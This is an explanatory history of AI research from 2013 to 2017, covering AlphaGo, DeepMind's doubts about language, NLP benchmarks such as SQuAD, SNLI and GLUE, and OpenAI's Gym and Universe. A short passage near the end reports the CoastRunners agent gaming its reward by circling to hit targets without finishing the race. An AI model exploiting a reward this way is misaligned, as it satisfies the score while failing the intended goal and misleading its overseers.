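In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess. A program that tried every line of play would have to consider roughly 10^360 of them in Go and 10^123 in chess. Chess programs instead look only some moves ahead and score the resulting positions with a formula. Nobody had found a formula that scored Go positions well enough, and the best Go programs played like strong amateurs.

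DeepMind's program AlphaGo used neural networks to pick out promising moves and judge positions. Silver, Huang and colleagues built it in four steps, which they described in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016).

AlphaGo's training began with supervised learning. A policy network received a board position and gave a probability to each legal move. It learned from 30 million positions from games people had played on an internet Go server. The human player's move was the label, and the training objective was the same as AlexNet's. The network correctly predicted 57.0% of human moves in games it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.

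Predicting human moves isn't the same as winning, so Silver and colleagues then improved a copy of the network with reinforcement learning. It played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself and got a reward z of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. After each game, training changed the network's weights ρ in this direction for every move a it had made in a position s:

Δρ ∝ z · ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂ρ

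The training update makes every move the network played more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. Some bad moves are reinforced because they occurred in a win, but over many games good moves are reinforced more. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong program that simulated 100,000 games per move.

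The third step was to train a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. Silver and colleagues first trained it on complete human games, but it memorized their outcomes. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network could predict the result by recognizing the game. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. They then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the improved policy network had played against itself. The errors became 0.226 and 0.234, so the network was almost as accurate on new positions as on those used in training.

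During a match, AlphaGo combined these networks in a tree search. It explored thousands of possible continuations, and at each position it followed the move with the highest total of

Q + c · P / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average result of the continuations already tried after a move, P is the probability that the policy network gives the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The factor c sets how much the second term counts. Suppose move A has Q = 0.50, P = 0.40 and N = 9, and move B has Q = 0.45, P = 0.20 and N = 1. If c is 1, the totals are 0.54 for A and 0.55 for B, so the search tries B. If B's average result stays the same, its total drops to about 0.52, and the search goes back to A. The search therefore spends most of its time on good moves but still checks plausible alternatives.

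When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged two evaluations of it, one from the value network and one from quickly playing the game out to the end with a simpler policy. It used this average to update the estimated value, Q, of each move that had led there. When the search ended, it played the move it had tried most often.

In AlphaGo's search, the policy network trained only to imitate people worked better than the one improved by reinforcement learning, even though it was the weaker player. Silver and colleagues suggested that this was because people choose from a wider range of good moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. Human games were therefore important to AlphaGo, though its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero did without them.

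### The match against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs while running on a single machine. In October 2015, a version running on many machines beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. No program had beaten a professional at the full game without a head start, and Go experts and AI researchers had thought this was at least a decade away. In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles.

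Most observers expected Lee to win. Fan was a 2-dan professional, while Lee held the top rank of 9-dan, and AlphaGo had had only five months to improve since playing Fan. According to the technology site Motherboard, Lee predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. AlphaGo won the first three games and the match. Lee won the fourth game and lost the fifth, which was close until the end. The 4–1 score surprised DeepMind as well. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, wrote that the milestone had come "a decade earlier than many predicted".

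In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move astonished commentators. Google put the chance that a human would have played it at 1 in 10,000. A program that only imitated human games would have been very unlikely to choose it, so self-play and search had added something to what AlphaGo learned from those games. Lee's 78th move in the fourth game was just as unlikely by the same measure, and AlphaGo responded with a mistake.

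### Why this looked like progress toward general AI

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* begins with the aim of creating a single algorithm for many challenging tasks, which it calls a central goal of general AI. It cites the definition of intelligence by Hutter and Legg, who also co-wrote the paper. DQN, the learning program it presents, fit that definition fairly well, since the same program learned 49 Atari games, each an environment that returned a reward. Starting each game with an untrained network does not disqualify DQN, because the definition covers how an agent learns from experience. But DQN had no way of carrying skills from one game to the next, whereas a person who learns Pong after Breakout can still play Breakout.

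DeepMind also emphasized how little human knowledge its researchers had built into the programs. DQN received pixels and a score, whereas Deep Blue had evaluated chess positions with a formula written by people. In *AlphaGo* (2016), Hassabis said the most significant thing was that the program had used general machine learning techniques to work out how to win. AlphaGo's policy network did receive a few hand-designed features of the position, but these raised its accuracy only from 55.7% to 57.0%.

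Games also let researchers compare their systems directly with people, and anyone could understand a win over the best Go player of the decade. The systems could get plenty of practice, because a game program can run day and night and keeps score automatically. AlphaGo's value network learned from 30 million positions that AlphaGo's own policy had produced, and DeepMind could produce more with faster computers.

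Kumaran and Hassabis called DQN the first demonstration of a general-purpose learning agent of its kind. They imagined asking the Google app to plan a backpacking trip through Europe. Unlike the games, such a trip has no running score, and nobody can replay it a million times to see which bookings worked. In the interview *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis said that problems suit AI methods of this kind when they have a huge number of possible solutions, enough data or a simulator, and a clear objective. Go has all of these, as does protein structure prediction, which DeepMind's AlphaFold later solved. Many everyday tasks lack a simulator or a clear objective. Even with both, DQN needed weeks of playing time to learn what a person picks up in hours, which became one of the main criticisms of reinforcement learning. After AlphaGo's match, Google wrote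 that a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities was still a long way off.

### The case against learning from text

Another reason DeepMind's founders preferred games was that they distrusted language as a source of intelligence. DeepMind's business plan, quoted in *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a book about Hassabis and the company, listed the idea "that language is intelligence expressed" among hypotheses that were influential but mistaken. Hassabis saw language as a system of symbols that could not by itself teach a machine to understand anything.

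The argument starts from databases like those AI researchers built in the 1990s, which might contain the statement that a dog has legs. If a system using such a database sees a dog, nothing in the database connects the word "legs" with the part of the picture that shows them. Adding more statements doesn't help, because they only connect words with other words. Hassabis called this the grounding problem.

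Pictures with labels could supply some of the missing connections, but Hassabis thought that understanding also requires action. In one conversation with Mallaby, he picked up a glass and said that someone who had read all of Wikipedia would probably not know that it would smash if he dropped it. They could read what it weighs, but if they had never picked anything up, they could not imagine how it would feel. He drew on the idea, from neuroscience research, that a creature cannot fully perceive the world unless it acts in it. On this view, a machine would need a robot body or a simulated world to act in.

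DQN offered some support for this view. Mnih and colleagues found that its network represented some Space Invaders screens similarly, even though they looked different, because their expected rewards were similar. For example, screens with and without the bunkers that shelter the player had similar representations near the end of a level, when the bunkers matter little. The network had learned the bunkers' value from the consequences of its actions, without having a word for them.

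But these games grounded an agent only in a very small world. Breakout taught it nothing about the weight of real objects, and AlphaGo received the board as a grid of numbers. If text was too far removed from the physical world, so were most of the games that DeepMind used. The grounding argument supported robots and realistic simulations more strongly than it supported Atari or Go. It also did not establish how much a machine could learn from text before the lack of experience held it back, and nobody had the evidence to settle that in 2010.

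### What Hassabis thinks he got wrong

After OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, Hassabis told Mallaby that he had misjudged two things, one of which was how grounded language is. He now thinks it is more grounded than he and his colleagues had believed. Companies hire people to test language models and give feedback on their answers. Because those people have experienced the world, the models in effect learn grounding from them. The same reasoning could extend to the training text, since people who have dropped and broken glasses also write about it.

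Hassabis also overestimated how varied human behavior is, and so underestimated how much of it text could cover. He would once have guessed that describing all possible human behavior would take perhaps 10^50 bits. He now puts the number of possible human experiences at around ten trillion, or 10^13, because the internet's roughly fourteen trillion words seem to cover most of them. He said he would have expected training on all those words to produce a poor model, and he calls the actual results "unreasonably effective".

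The estimate is loose because counting words is not the same as counting experiences, and Mallaby notes that the internet may leave out minority languages and cultures. Hassabis also reached it by working backward from the models' success. Still, the point about quantity answers a doubt that Mikolov had shared in 2012.

Since then, Hassabis has moved away from the claim about action as well. In the 2026 interview, he says that DeepMind's video models have learned a kind of intuitive physics, such as how liquids flow and how shadows fall, from a few billion videos alone. These models learn from more than words, but without physical interaction. He has no doubt that foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include today's language models, will form the backbone of any future general AI. He considers it an open question whether making them larger will be enough, and he would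 not be surprised if general AI required a few more advances as important as deep reinforcement learning.

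## Supervised learning for one language task at a time, 2013 to 2018

While DeepMind trained agents on games, many language researchers followed AlexNet's example more closely. They chose a single task, such as translation or answering questions about a passage, and collected thousands of examples with the right answers. Then they designed a neural network for that task and compared its score with other groups' on a public leaderboard.

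### Translating whole sentences

A neural network works with numbers, so it first replaces each word with a word vector, typically a list of 100 to 300 numbers. Researchers trained these vectors on ordinary text so that words used in similar contexts got similar vectors. "ABC" ends up close to "NBC", for example, so a network that learns something about one from its labeled examples can partly apply it to the other. Most systems of this period therefore learned something from unlabeled text, but only about single words, each of which had the same vector in every sentence.

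To translate whole sentences, several researchers, including Sutskever of the AlexNet team, built systems from two recurrent networks in 2014. The encoder reads the source sentence and compresses it into a single vector. The decoder is in effect a language model that predicts each word of the translation from that vector and the words before it. But the researchers trained it on sentences paired with their translations and used it only to translate.

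The vector c has the same size however long the sentence is, and translations got much worse as sentences got longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, let the decoder look back at the source sentence instead. Their encoder keeps a separate vector hⱼ for each source word. Before the decoder writes word i, a small network gives every source word a score eᵢⱼ for how relevant it is at that point. The scores become weights, and the weights produce a new c for each word of the translation:

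αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σ exp(eᵢₖ), with the sum running over every source word k

cᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ · hⱼ, with the sum running over every source word j

Researchers call this attention. The French for "the" can be "le", "la", "les" or "l'", depending on the next word. If the weights for translating "the" in "the man" are 0.6 for "the" and 0.4 for "man", cᵢ contains information about both words, so the decoder can correctly choose "l'" for "l'homme". The network learns the weights from the translations, so nobody has to label which words belong together.

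BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with human translations. On English-to-French news, attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8, and longer training raised it to 28.5. A conventional system that translated phrase by phrase scored 33.3. Much of the gap came from rare words, since the network's vocabulary included only the 30,000 most common words in each language. On sentences without unknown words, the network scored 36.2 and the conventional system 35.6.

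Google solved much of the problem of translating rare words by splitting them into pieces, such as "feud" into "fe" and "ud". *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) described a much deeper network with attention that Google built for its translation service. In side-by-side comparisons of simple, isolated sentences, people found 60% fewer errors on average in its translations than in those of Google's phrase-based system. Few other lines of AI research had improved a product so much. Wu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to raise the BLEU score directly, and it did rise, but human judges did not find the translations better.

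### Reading comprehension

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, wanted to do for reading what ImageNet had done for vision. They took 536 of Wikipedia's most prominent articles and paid workers to write up to five questions about each paragraph and highlight the answers in the text. The workers had to write the questions in their own words, so the website blocked copying and pasting. The resulting Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, had 107,785 questions. For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" was "gravity", from a paragraph that described precipitation as falling "under gravity".

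SQuAD has two scores. Exact match is the percentage of answers that are identical to one that a person gave, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of words in the system's answer that are also in the human answer, and recall is the share of words in the human answer that are also in the system's. If the human answer is "gravity" and the system answers "under gravity", its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is about 0.67, while its exact match is 0.

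Rajpurkar and colleagues measured human performance by collecting at least two more answers to each test question, treating one of these as the human attempt, and comparing it with the others. The human score was 77.0 on exact match and 86.8 on F1. People mostly lost points by highlighting slightly different words, such as "monsoon trough" instead of "movement of the monsoon trough". A simple statistical model with hand-designed features scored 40.4 and 51.0.

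The leaderboard filled up quickly. One of the leading systems at the end of 2016 was BiDAF, by Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016), in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*. It starts with word vectors and uses recurrent networks to adjust them to the surrounding words. It then applies attention in both directions, finding the question words that matter most for each word of the paragraph and the paragraph words most similar to the question. From all this, it calculates two probabilities for every position in the paragraph, one that the answer starts there and one that it ends there. It chooses the start k and end l that give the largest value of

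p_start(k) · p_end(l), where l cannot come before k

Suppose the probability that the answer starts is 0.3 at "under" and 0.6 at "gravity", and the probability that it ends at "gravity" is 0.9. Multiplying the start and end probabilities gives 0.27 for "under gravity" and 0.54 for "gravity", so BiDAF outputs "gravity". Training raises the probabilities of the correct start and end. The network can only select its answer from the paragraph's text.

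Twelve copies of BiDAF together reached an F1 of 81.1 about six months after the dataset came out. Seo and colleagues also showed where the gains came from by removing one part at a time and retraining the network. On the development questions, F1 fell from 77.3 to 67.7 without attention to the question words, and to 73.7 without attention to the passage words. Removing the word vectors, the only part learned from unlabeled text, caused the largest drop, to 66.8. Researchers could therefore credit progress to a particular idea. The network had only about 2.6 million parameters and took 20 hours to train on one graphics card, so a university group could test its own ideas.

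In January 2018, Microsoft and the Chinese company Alibaba announced that they had passed the human score on SQuAD. By then the leaderboard used a revised version of the test, on which people scored 82.304 for exact match and 91.221 for F1, according to *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020). Microsoft's system scored 82.650 on exact match and Alibaba's scored 82.44. Fortune covered the results in *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018), and Alizila, Alibaba's own news site, in *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*.

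The margins were tiny, about 14 questions for Alibaba and 35 for Microsoft, on a test set that contained roughly a tenth of the dataset's questions. The claims also concerned only exact match, the measure on which people lose points for harmless differences in wording. The human score depended on how it was measured, and *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a competing dataset, had reported a human F1 of only 80.7 on SQuAD. The British fact-checking organization Full Fact (2018) rejected the claim that computers were getting better than people at reading. It quoted the test's creator, who considered even elementary school reading comprehension harder.

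### Inference between sentences

Another popular task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), Bowman, Angeli and colleagues argued that nearly every question about meaning can be reduced to what a sentence implies and contradicts. *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (2016) cites an earlier argument that mastering such inferences is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for a machine to truly understand language.

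Bowman and colleagues showed workers a photograph's caption without the photograph and asked for three new captions. The instructions used "Two dogs are running through a field" as an example. "There are animals outdoors" is definitely true of the same photo, so it is an entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, so it is neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction. About 2,500 workers helped produce the 570,152 sentence pairs in the Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) corpus. In each pair, the original caption is the premise and the new one is the hypothesis.

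At first, a recurrent network labeled 77.6% of test pairs correctly, compared with about a third for guessing. A simpler classifier that relied mostly on which words and word pairs occurred scored 78.2%. All the models wrongly labeled "A man bit a dog" as following from a caption about a dog biting a man in padded arm protection.

Bowman and colleagues hoped that a network trained on this task would learn about meaning in general, and they tested this on SICK, a smaller inference dataset. A network trained only on SNLI scored 46.7% there, and one trained only on SICK scored 71.3%. Training on SNLI and then on SICK raised the score to 80.8%. This success with pre-training and fine-tuning on labeled data suggested that large labeled datasets might eventually produce general language skills. But the same method failed on a third dataset, which had only 800 training examples and an unfamiliar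 style of text.

### Facebook's toy stories

Facebook AI Research tried to apply labeled data more directly to reasoning. Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, pointed out that a science exam question requires many skills at once, so a wrong answer doesn't show which skill is missing. They wrote a program that simulates people moving and handling objects, and used it to generate short stories with questions. Their 20 tasks, known as bAbI, each test one skill. A system passes a task if it answers at least 95% of the questions correctly after training on 1,000.

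Mikolov, who by then worked at Facebook, was one of Weston's co-authors, and the project resembled the simulated world that Mikolov had proposed in 2012. Weston and colleagues worried that big datasets would keep researchers attached to simple methods. Their example was n-gram language models, which worked well with large amounts of data but were far from understanding text. They also released the stories in Hindi, and in English with the words scrambled beyond recognition. They thought a good learning method should do about equally well on all the versions, so anything a system had learned from other text could be of little help.

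Facebook's own candidate was the memory network, which stores each sentence of a story as a separate memory. Suppose a story contains the sentences "John is in the playground" and "John picked up the football". To answer the question "Where is the football?", the network first selects the sentence that best matches the question, which is the one about John picking it up. It then selects the sentence that best matches both the question and the one it just selected, which gives John's location. Finally, it ranks the possible answers and chooses "playground". Training required labels for the relevant sentences as well as the answers.

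The original version always looked up two sentences and ignored the order of words. The extended version could look up more sentences and took some account of word order. These are some of the results, along with those of a standard recurrent network that learned from the answers alone:

| Skill | What the system has to work out | Recurrent network (%) | Original memory network (%) | Extended memory network (%) |
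|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Combining two facts | Where an object is, from who took it and where that person is | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Word order | What is north of the bedroom, as opposed to what the bedroom is north of | 61 | 71 | 100 |
| Deduction | What Gertrude the sheep fears, if sheep fear wolves | 21 | 74 | 100 |
| Counting | How many objects someone is holding | 49 | 68 | 85 |
| Finding a path | Which way to walk from one room to another | 8 | 0 | 36 |
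| Average of all 20 tasks | | 49 | 75 | 93 |

The extended network failed four tasks. With up to 10,000 training questions, it could learn to count and list objects, but still could not find paths or reason about positions. Weston and colleagues thought those tasks required a general search procedure, which the network lacked.

In *End-To-End Memory Networks*, Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015) replaced the choice of a single sentence with attention over all the sentences. This let their network learn with much less supervision, and it worked about as well as recurrent networks as a language model. However, in *Long-Term Memory Networks for Question Answering*, Ma, Chitta and colleagues (2017) complained that many networks with memory could produce only one-word answers and needed large amounts of training data.

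bAbI was also a very small world, with about 150 words and typically four characters. Weston and colleagues were careful to say that failure on a task was more informative than success, because a system that passed all 20 could still be far from full reasoning. Researchers still use the tasks as a controlled test, for instance in *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025).

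### Distracting sentences

A system could score well on SQuAD by understanding the question or by looking for a phrase of the right type near words from the question, and the score did not show which it had done. Jia and Liang (2017) designed a test to distinguish the two in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. Liang had also worked on SQuAD.

Jia and Liang added a sentence to the end of each paragraph that resembled the question but did not answer it. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", a program changed "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign". It then picked a fake answer of a suitable type, "Central Park", and combined it with the altered question to form the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Workers corrected the grammar and threw out sentences that were still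 ungrammatical or conflicted with the correct answer. When several versions remained, Jia and Liang used the one that produced the system's worst answer.

When Jia and Liang added a misleading sentence to each passage, the average F1 of 16 published question-answering systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4. BiDAF had correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, but it answered "Jeff Dean" after they added a sentence about a quarterback of that name in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". When the four systems they studied most closely changed a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time.

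People's F1 score also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of this drop came from counting the worst of several attempts. Jia and Liang therefore also tested a single added sentence, chosen at random. People then scored 89.2, while the 16 systems averaged about 47. The reading systems often did not react to changes that gave a sentence a different meaning, whereas image recognition programs can fail because of changes too small for a person to see.

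Training BiDAF on paragraphs with added distracting sentences raised its F1 on the altered test from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang moved the distracting sentence to the beginning of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained system scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers.

*Question Answering Survey* (2021) reports that a later version of SQuAD added 53,775 questions that the paragraph does not answer. This made it harder for a system to succeed by choosing the most similar phrase, because it also had to recognize when the paragraph contained no answer.

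### Guessing the label from half the input

SNLI had a different weakness, in that many of its labels could be predicted without the premise. The labels describe how a hypothesis relates to a premise, so a system given only the hypothesis should do no better than guessing. For *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, it scored about 53%. Bowman, who had led the work on SNLI, was a co-author.

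The clues came from how workers wrote their sentences. To contradict a caption, they often used "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. Many captions described dogs, which probably explains why "cat" also indicated a contradiction. For entailments, workers replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". The instructions included an example with the same kind of replacement. It used the word "outdoors", which became another sign of entailment. Neutral sentences tended to be longer because workers added a reason or purpose.

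Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test pairs into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three leading systems scored 86.5% overall, with 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. Pairs with clues thus raised its overall score considerably. But 72.7% is about twice what guessing would achieve, so the system had learned something from comparing the sentences.

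Removing the easy examples would not solve the problem. If researchers deleted every contradiction that contained "no", the word would become a sign that a pair was not a contradiction. They would also lose useful examples, such as those that depend on knowing that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues preferred to balance such clues across the labels or to change how workers wrote the sentences. *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, later used the second approach. Models given only the hypothesis scored about 60% on sentences by ordinary workers and up to 14 points lower on sentences by experts.

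The problem was widespread. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) describes a study by Poliak and colleagues in which models that saw only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets. Researchers nevertheless kept using the datasets, and *Lost in Inference* (2024) evaluated large language models on SNLI and MultiNLI.

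### GLUE and the move to many tasks

Another response was to judge systems on several datasets instead of one. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing tasks into a benchmark with a single average score. The tasks included judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive and whether two questions mean the same thing. They also included MultiNLI and a task based on SQuAD. Training sets ranged from 634 examples to 393,000. A network trained only on 634 examples would probably do badly, so Wang and colleagues expected the small datasets to favor systems that carried knowledge from one task to another. They kept some of the test answers private to prevent cheating.

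They also wrote a separate set of 1,100 examples to find out what the systems could not do. To avoid the problem with SNLI, they made small changes to existing sentences, so that pairs with different labels looked similar. When they repeated Gururangan's check, the hypothesis-only classifiers scored 32.7% and 36.4%, close to chance.

The best system in the first experiments averaged 70.0 across the nine tasks. It used attention and ELMo, and it trained on all the tasks together. An otherwise similar system with a separate network for each task scored 66.5. ELMo replaces fixed word vectors with ones that depend on the rest of the sentence, which it gets from a pair of language models trained on unlabeled text. Without ELMo, the score was 65.6. On a task about what a pronoun refers to, no system did better than always giving the most common answer. On the separate examples, where 100 is perfect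 and uninformed guessing gives about 0, the best score was 28, while people scored 80 on a sample of them.

A second benchmark from 2018, decaNLP, went further than GLUE by turning ten tasks, including summarization and semantic parsing, into question answering. Wang and colleagues, who created GLUE, considered this more ambitious but less practical for the time being. GLUE let developers choose how a system acquired the knowledge it shared across tasks. Later in 2018, OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT took the lead on GLUE with knowledge learned mainly by predicting words in unlabeled text.

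## OpenAI's 2016 plan for one agent across many environments

Two years before it released GPT, OpenAI was pursuing general AI mainly through agents that learn by acting. Sutskever, its research director, thought researchers did not yet know how to build general AI, and he discussed what was missing in emails with Elon Musk, who co-founded and funded OpenAI. OpenAI (2024) published the emails, with some passages blacked out, during a legal dispute with Musk.

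On February 19, 2016, Musk wrote that AI researchers were taking surprisingly long to "figure out concepts". He said linking many neural networks sounded like the right approach, or at least a key part of it. Sutskever replied that concepts were only one of several unsolved problems. He also listed unsupervised learning (learning without labels), transfer learning (applying skills from one task to another), and learning throughout an agent's lifetime. He added that "we're also doing pretty badly with language right now".

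Sutskever mainly argued that nobody could build AI yet because researchers lacked key ideas. He saw no way to tell whether computers were also too slow. He said that powerful ideas came from top people, and that massive computer clusters were well worth getting but "play a less important role".

By June 2017, Sutskever had changed his mind about clusters. He told Musk that a big cluster used to let a laboratory run more experiments at once but could not make a single large experiment run quickly, so a university group could compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of processors, and he now attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly.

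### The technical goals of June 2016

OpenAI (2016) published its technical goals on June 20 under the names of four founders, Sutskever, Musk, Greg Brockman and Sam Altman. They wanted a "living metric" of how well an agent achieves its user's intended goal in a wide range of environments. These would include games, robotics and language-based tasks, and would share a format for observations and actions so that a single agent could run in all of them.

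OpenAI planned three projects to raise the score. The first was to get an off-the-shelf robot to do basic housework, although OpenAI's later robot work centered on a robotic hand. The second was to build an agent with a useful understanding of language, and the third was to build a single agent that could solve a wide variety of games. OpenAI expected progress on any of them to help the others, because it hoped to develop general learning algorithms while working on them.

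The language agent would carry out a complex task described in words and ask for clarification if the description was ambiguous. OpenAI thought there were promising algorithms for supervised language tasks such as question answering, grammatical analysis and translation, but none for carrying on a conversation, fully understanding a document or following complex instructions. It expected to develop new learning algorithms for those last three.

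OpenAI mentioned generative models, which learn to produce data like their training examples, but only as something that agents would need in order to learn games quickly. It did not mention language modeling, though language models are one kind of generative model. OpenAI may not have ruled language modeling out, since it reserved a significant part of its research for ideas outside the named projects, but it evidently did not consider text prediction an obvious route to conversation. In July, *Special projects* (Sutskever, Amodei and Altman, 2016) proposed a very large simulation in which many agents would interact for a long time and "discover language".

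The planned metric closely resembled Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which covers infinitely many environments. OpenAI, however, planned to use a limited set that its researchers could run and would change over time, and it gave no formula for combining the scores.

The two also defined success differently. For Legg and Hutter, an agent succeeds by collecting reward, whatever the environment gives it for. OpenAI wanted to measure how well an agent did what the user intended, which may differ from what the environment rewards. Legg and Hutter had also noted that an animal tested through rewards has to find out what the task is as well as how to do it, so a poor result could mean that it failed at either. An agent that understood instructions would avoid this problem, but OpenAI did not yet know how to build one.

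### Gym

OpenAI planned to build the metric from environments in Gym, its free software toolkit for reinforcement learning. Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016), in *OpenAI Gym*, describe a simple loop that works the same way in every environment. The training program first resets the environment, which returns an observation, such as the opening screen of a game. The agent chooses an action and the program passes it to the environment with a single command:

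observation, reward, done, info = env.step(action)

In Breakout, the action might be to move the paddle left. If the ball then knocks out a brick, the command returns the new screen, a reward, and "false" for done because the game is not over. The last item, info, holds diagnostic data. The agent then chooses its next action, and the loop repeats until done is "true".

Gym's first environments included Atari games, Go, simulated robots and small problems such as adding long numbers. Brockman and colleagues specified how environments should work but not how agents should, so researchers could use any learning method. Because a laboratory could improve an agent's final score simply by using more computing power, they also wanted researchers to report how quickly the agent learned, for instance how many games it needed to reach 90% of the best achievable score.

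Testing whether an agent had learned anything general was harder than in supervised learning, where researchers can hide the answers to a test set, as they later did for GLUE. Gym had no hidden environments, because running everyone's programs on them would have taken too much computation. Brockman and colleagues instead asked users to describe their methods and share their code, so that others could judge whether they had tuned an agent too closely to one task. Agents were supposed to learn each task from scratch, and Brockman and colleagues left sequences of related tasks for later.

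Gym became the standard interface for research on deep reinforcement learning, according to *Gymnasium* (2024), a paper on its successor. But Gym alone did not let one agent run in every environment, because their actions differ. An agent chooses one of a few joystick moves in Breakout, a point on the board in Go, and a set of forces in a robot simulation. A network built to choose joystick moves has no outputs for board points or forces.

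### Universe

OpenAI tried to solve this problem with Universe, released on December 5, 2016. People use the same screen, keyboard and mouse for every program, and Universe gave agents the same interface. An agent received the pixels on the screen and sent back key presses, mouse movements and clicks. The program did not need any changes, so in principle any software could become an environment. In a news story carried by MacSurfer, Brockman described the domain as "everything that a human can do with a computer".

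The documentation for OpenAI's *Universe* lists more than 1,000 environments, including Atari games, browser games and tasks on web pages. Only a few hundred came with a reward signal. In the others, an agent could observe and act, but a researcher had to add a reward before training it with reinforcement learning. Universe also ran in real time, by default at 60 frames per second, so a car in a racing game kept moving while the agent computed its next action, whereas a game in Gym waits for that action.

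Sutskever compared Universe to ImageNet. He told MIT Technology Review that the platform's most important product would be general-purpose algorithms that could learn from experience in many domains and apply it to a new problem, including in robotics and language. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI, wrote in *Issue 19* of the newsletter *Import AI* (2016) that AI's "new strategic battleground" was environments and computation rather than fixed datasets.

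One of the first experiments showed how a reward can differ from what the user intended. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Their agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit three targets each time they reappeared. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent scored 20% higher on average than human players, even though its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. This behavior would count as success under Legg and Hutter's formula but as failure under the metric OpenAI had planned, though someone would have to notice that the boat never finished, because the score did not show it.

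Universe did not produce the general agent that OpenAI had hoped for. At its release, Sutskever said that OpenAI's agents could already transfer some of what they learned from one driving game to another. But in his June 2017 update to Musk, he wrote that "we're not where we want to be" in the work on learning new games rapidly. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, later recalled that the team tried to train one agent on many environments together. According to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a summary of a 2025 interview, the system was unwieldy and the models did not generalize.

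OpenAI eventually dropped Universe in favor of Retro, a collection of games from older consoles, and so retreated from the idea of agents that could use any program on a computer. The full version, OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018), had over 1,000 games. OpenAI intended it for studying whether agents could generalize between games with similar ideas but different graphics, and acknowledged that most earlier research had trained agents for single tasks.

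### Learning to use web pages

Karpathy, who led the work on web pages at OpenAI, wanted agents to do things that people do on a computer. He and his colleagues called this part of Universe "World of Bits". A web page contains text, forms and buttons, so an agent has to understand some language as well as control a mouse. A web page also has no score, so someone has to decide what should earn a reward.

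In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to write questions that could be answered on real websites and to demonstrate how to find the answers. The researchers saved the web traffic from these demonstrations to create an approximate offline copy of each site, because a live site might change between experiments. The paper also included MiniWoB, a set of much simpler tasks on pages of 160 by 210 pixels. The agents learned first by imitating the demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning. They succeeded on a range of tasks, but even on the simple pages they had plenty of room for improvement.

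Web tasks had the same sparse-reward problem as Montezuma's Revenge. Suppose an agent has to make three correct clicks in a row, and the screen is divided into 100 cells, only one of which is right each time. The chance that a random attempt succeeds is

(1/100) × (1/100) × (1/100) = 1/1,000,000

The agent would need about 693,000 attempts for an even chance of succeeding once, which would take about 24 days at one click per second. If the task requires five correct clicks, the chance of success on each attempt falls to one in ten billion, and an even chance of succeeding once would take about 1,100 years. Running 100 copies at once would reduce this to 11 years. Typing adds to the difficulty, since only one of the 17,576 possible three-letter sequences spells "bob".

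If the reward comes only at the end, a failed attempt with two correct clicks earns no more than one with no correct clicks, so the agent gets no signal that it was close.

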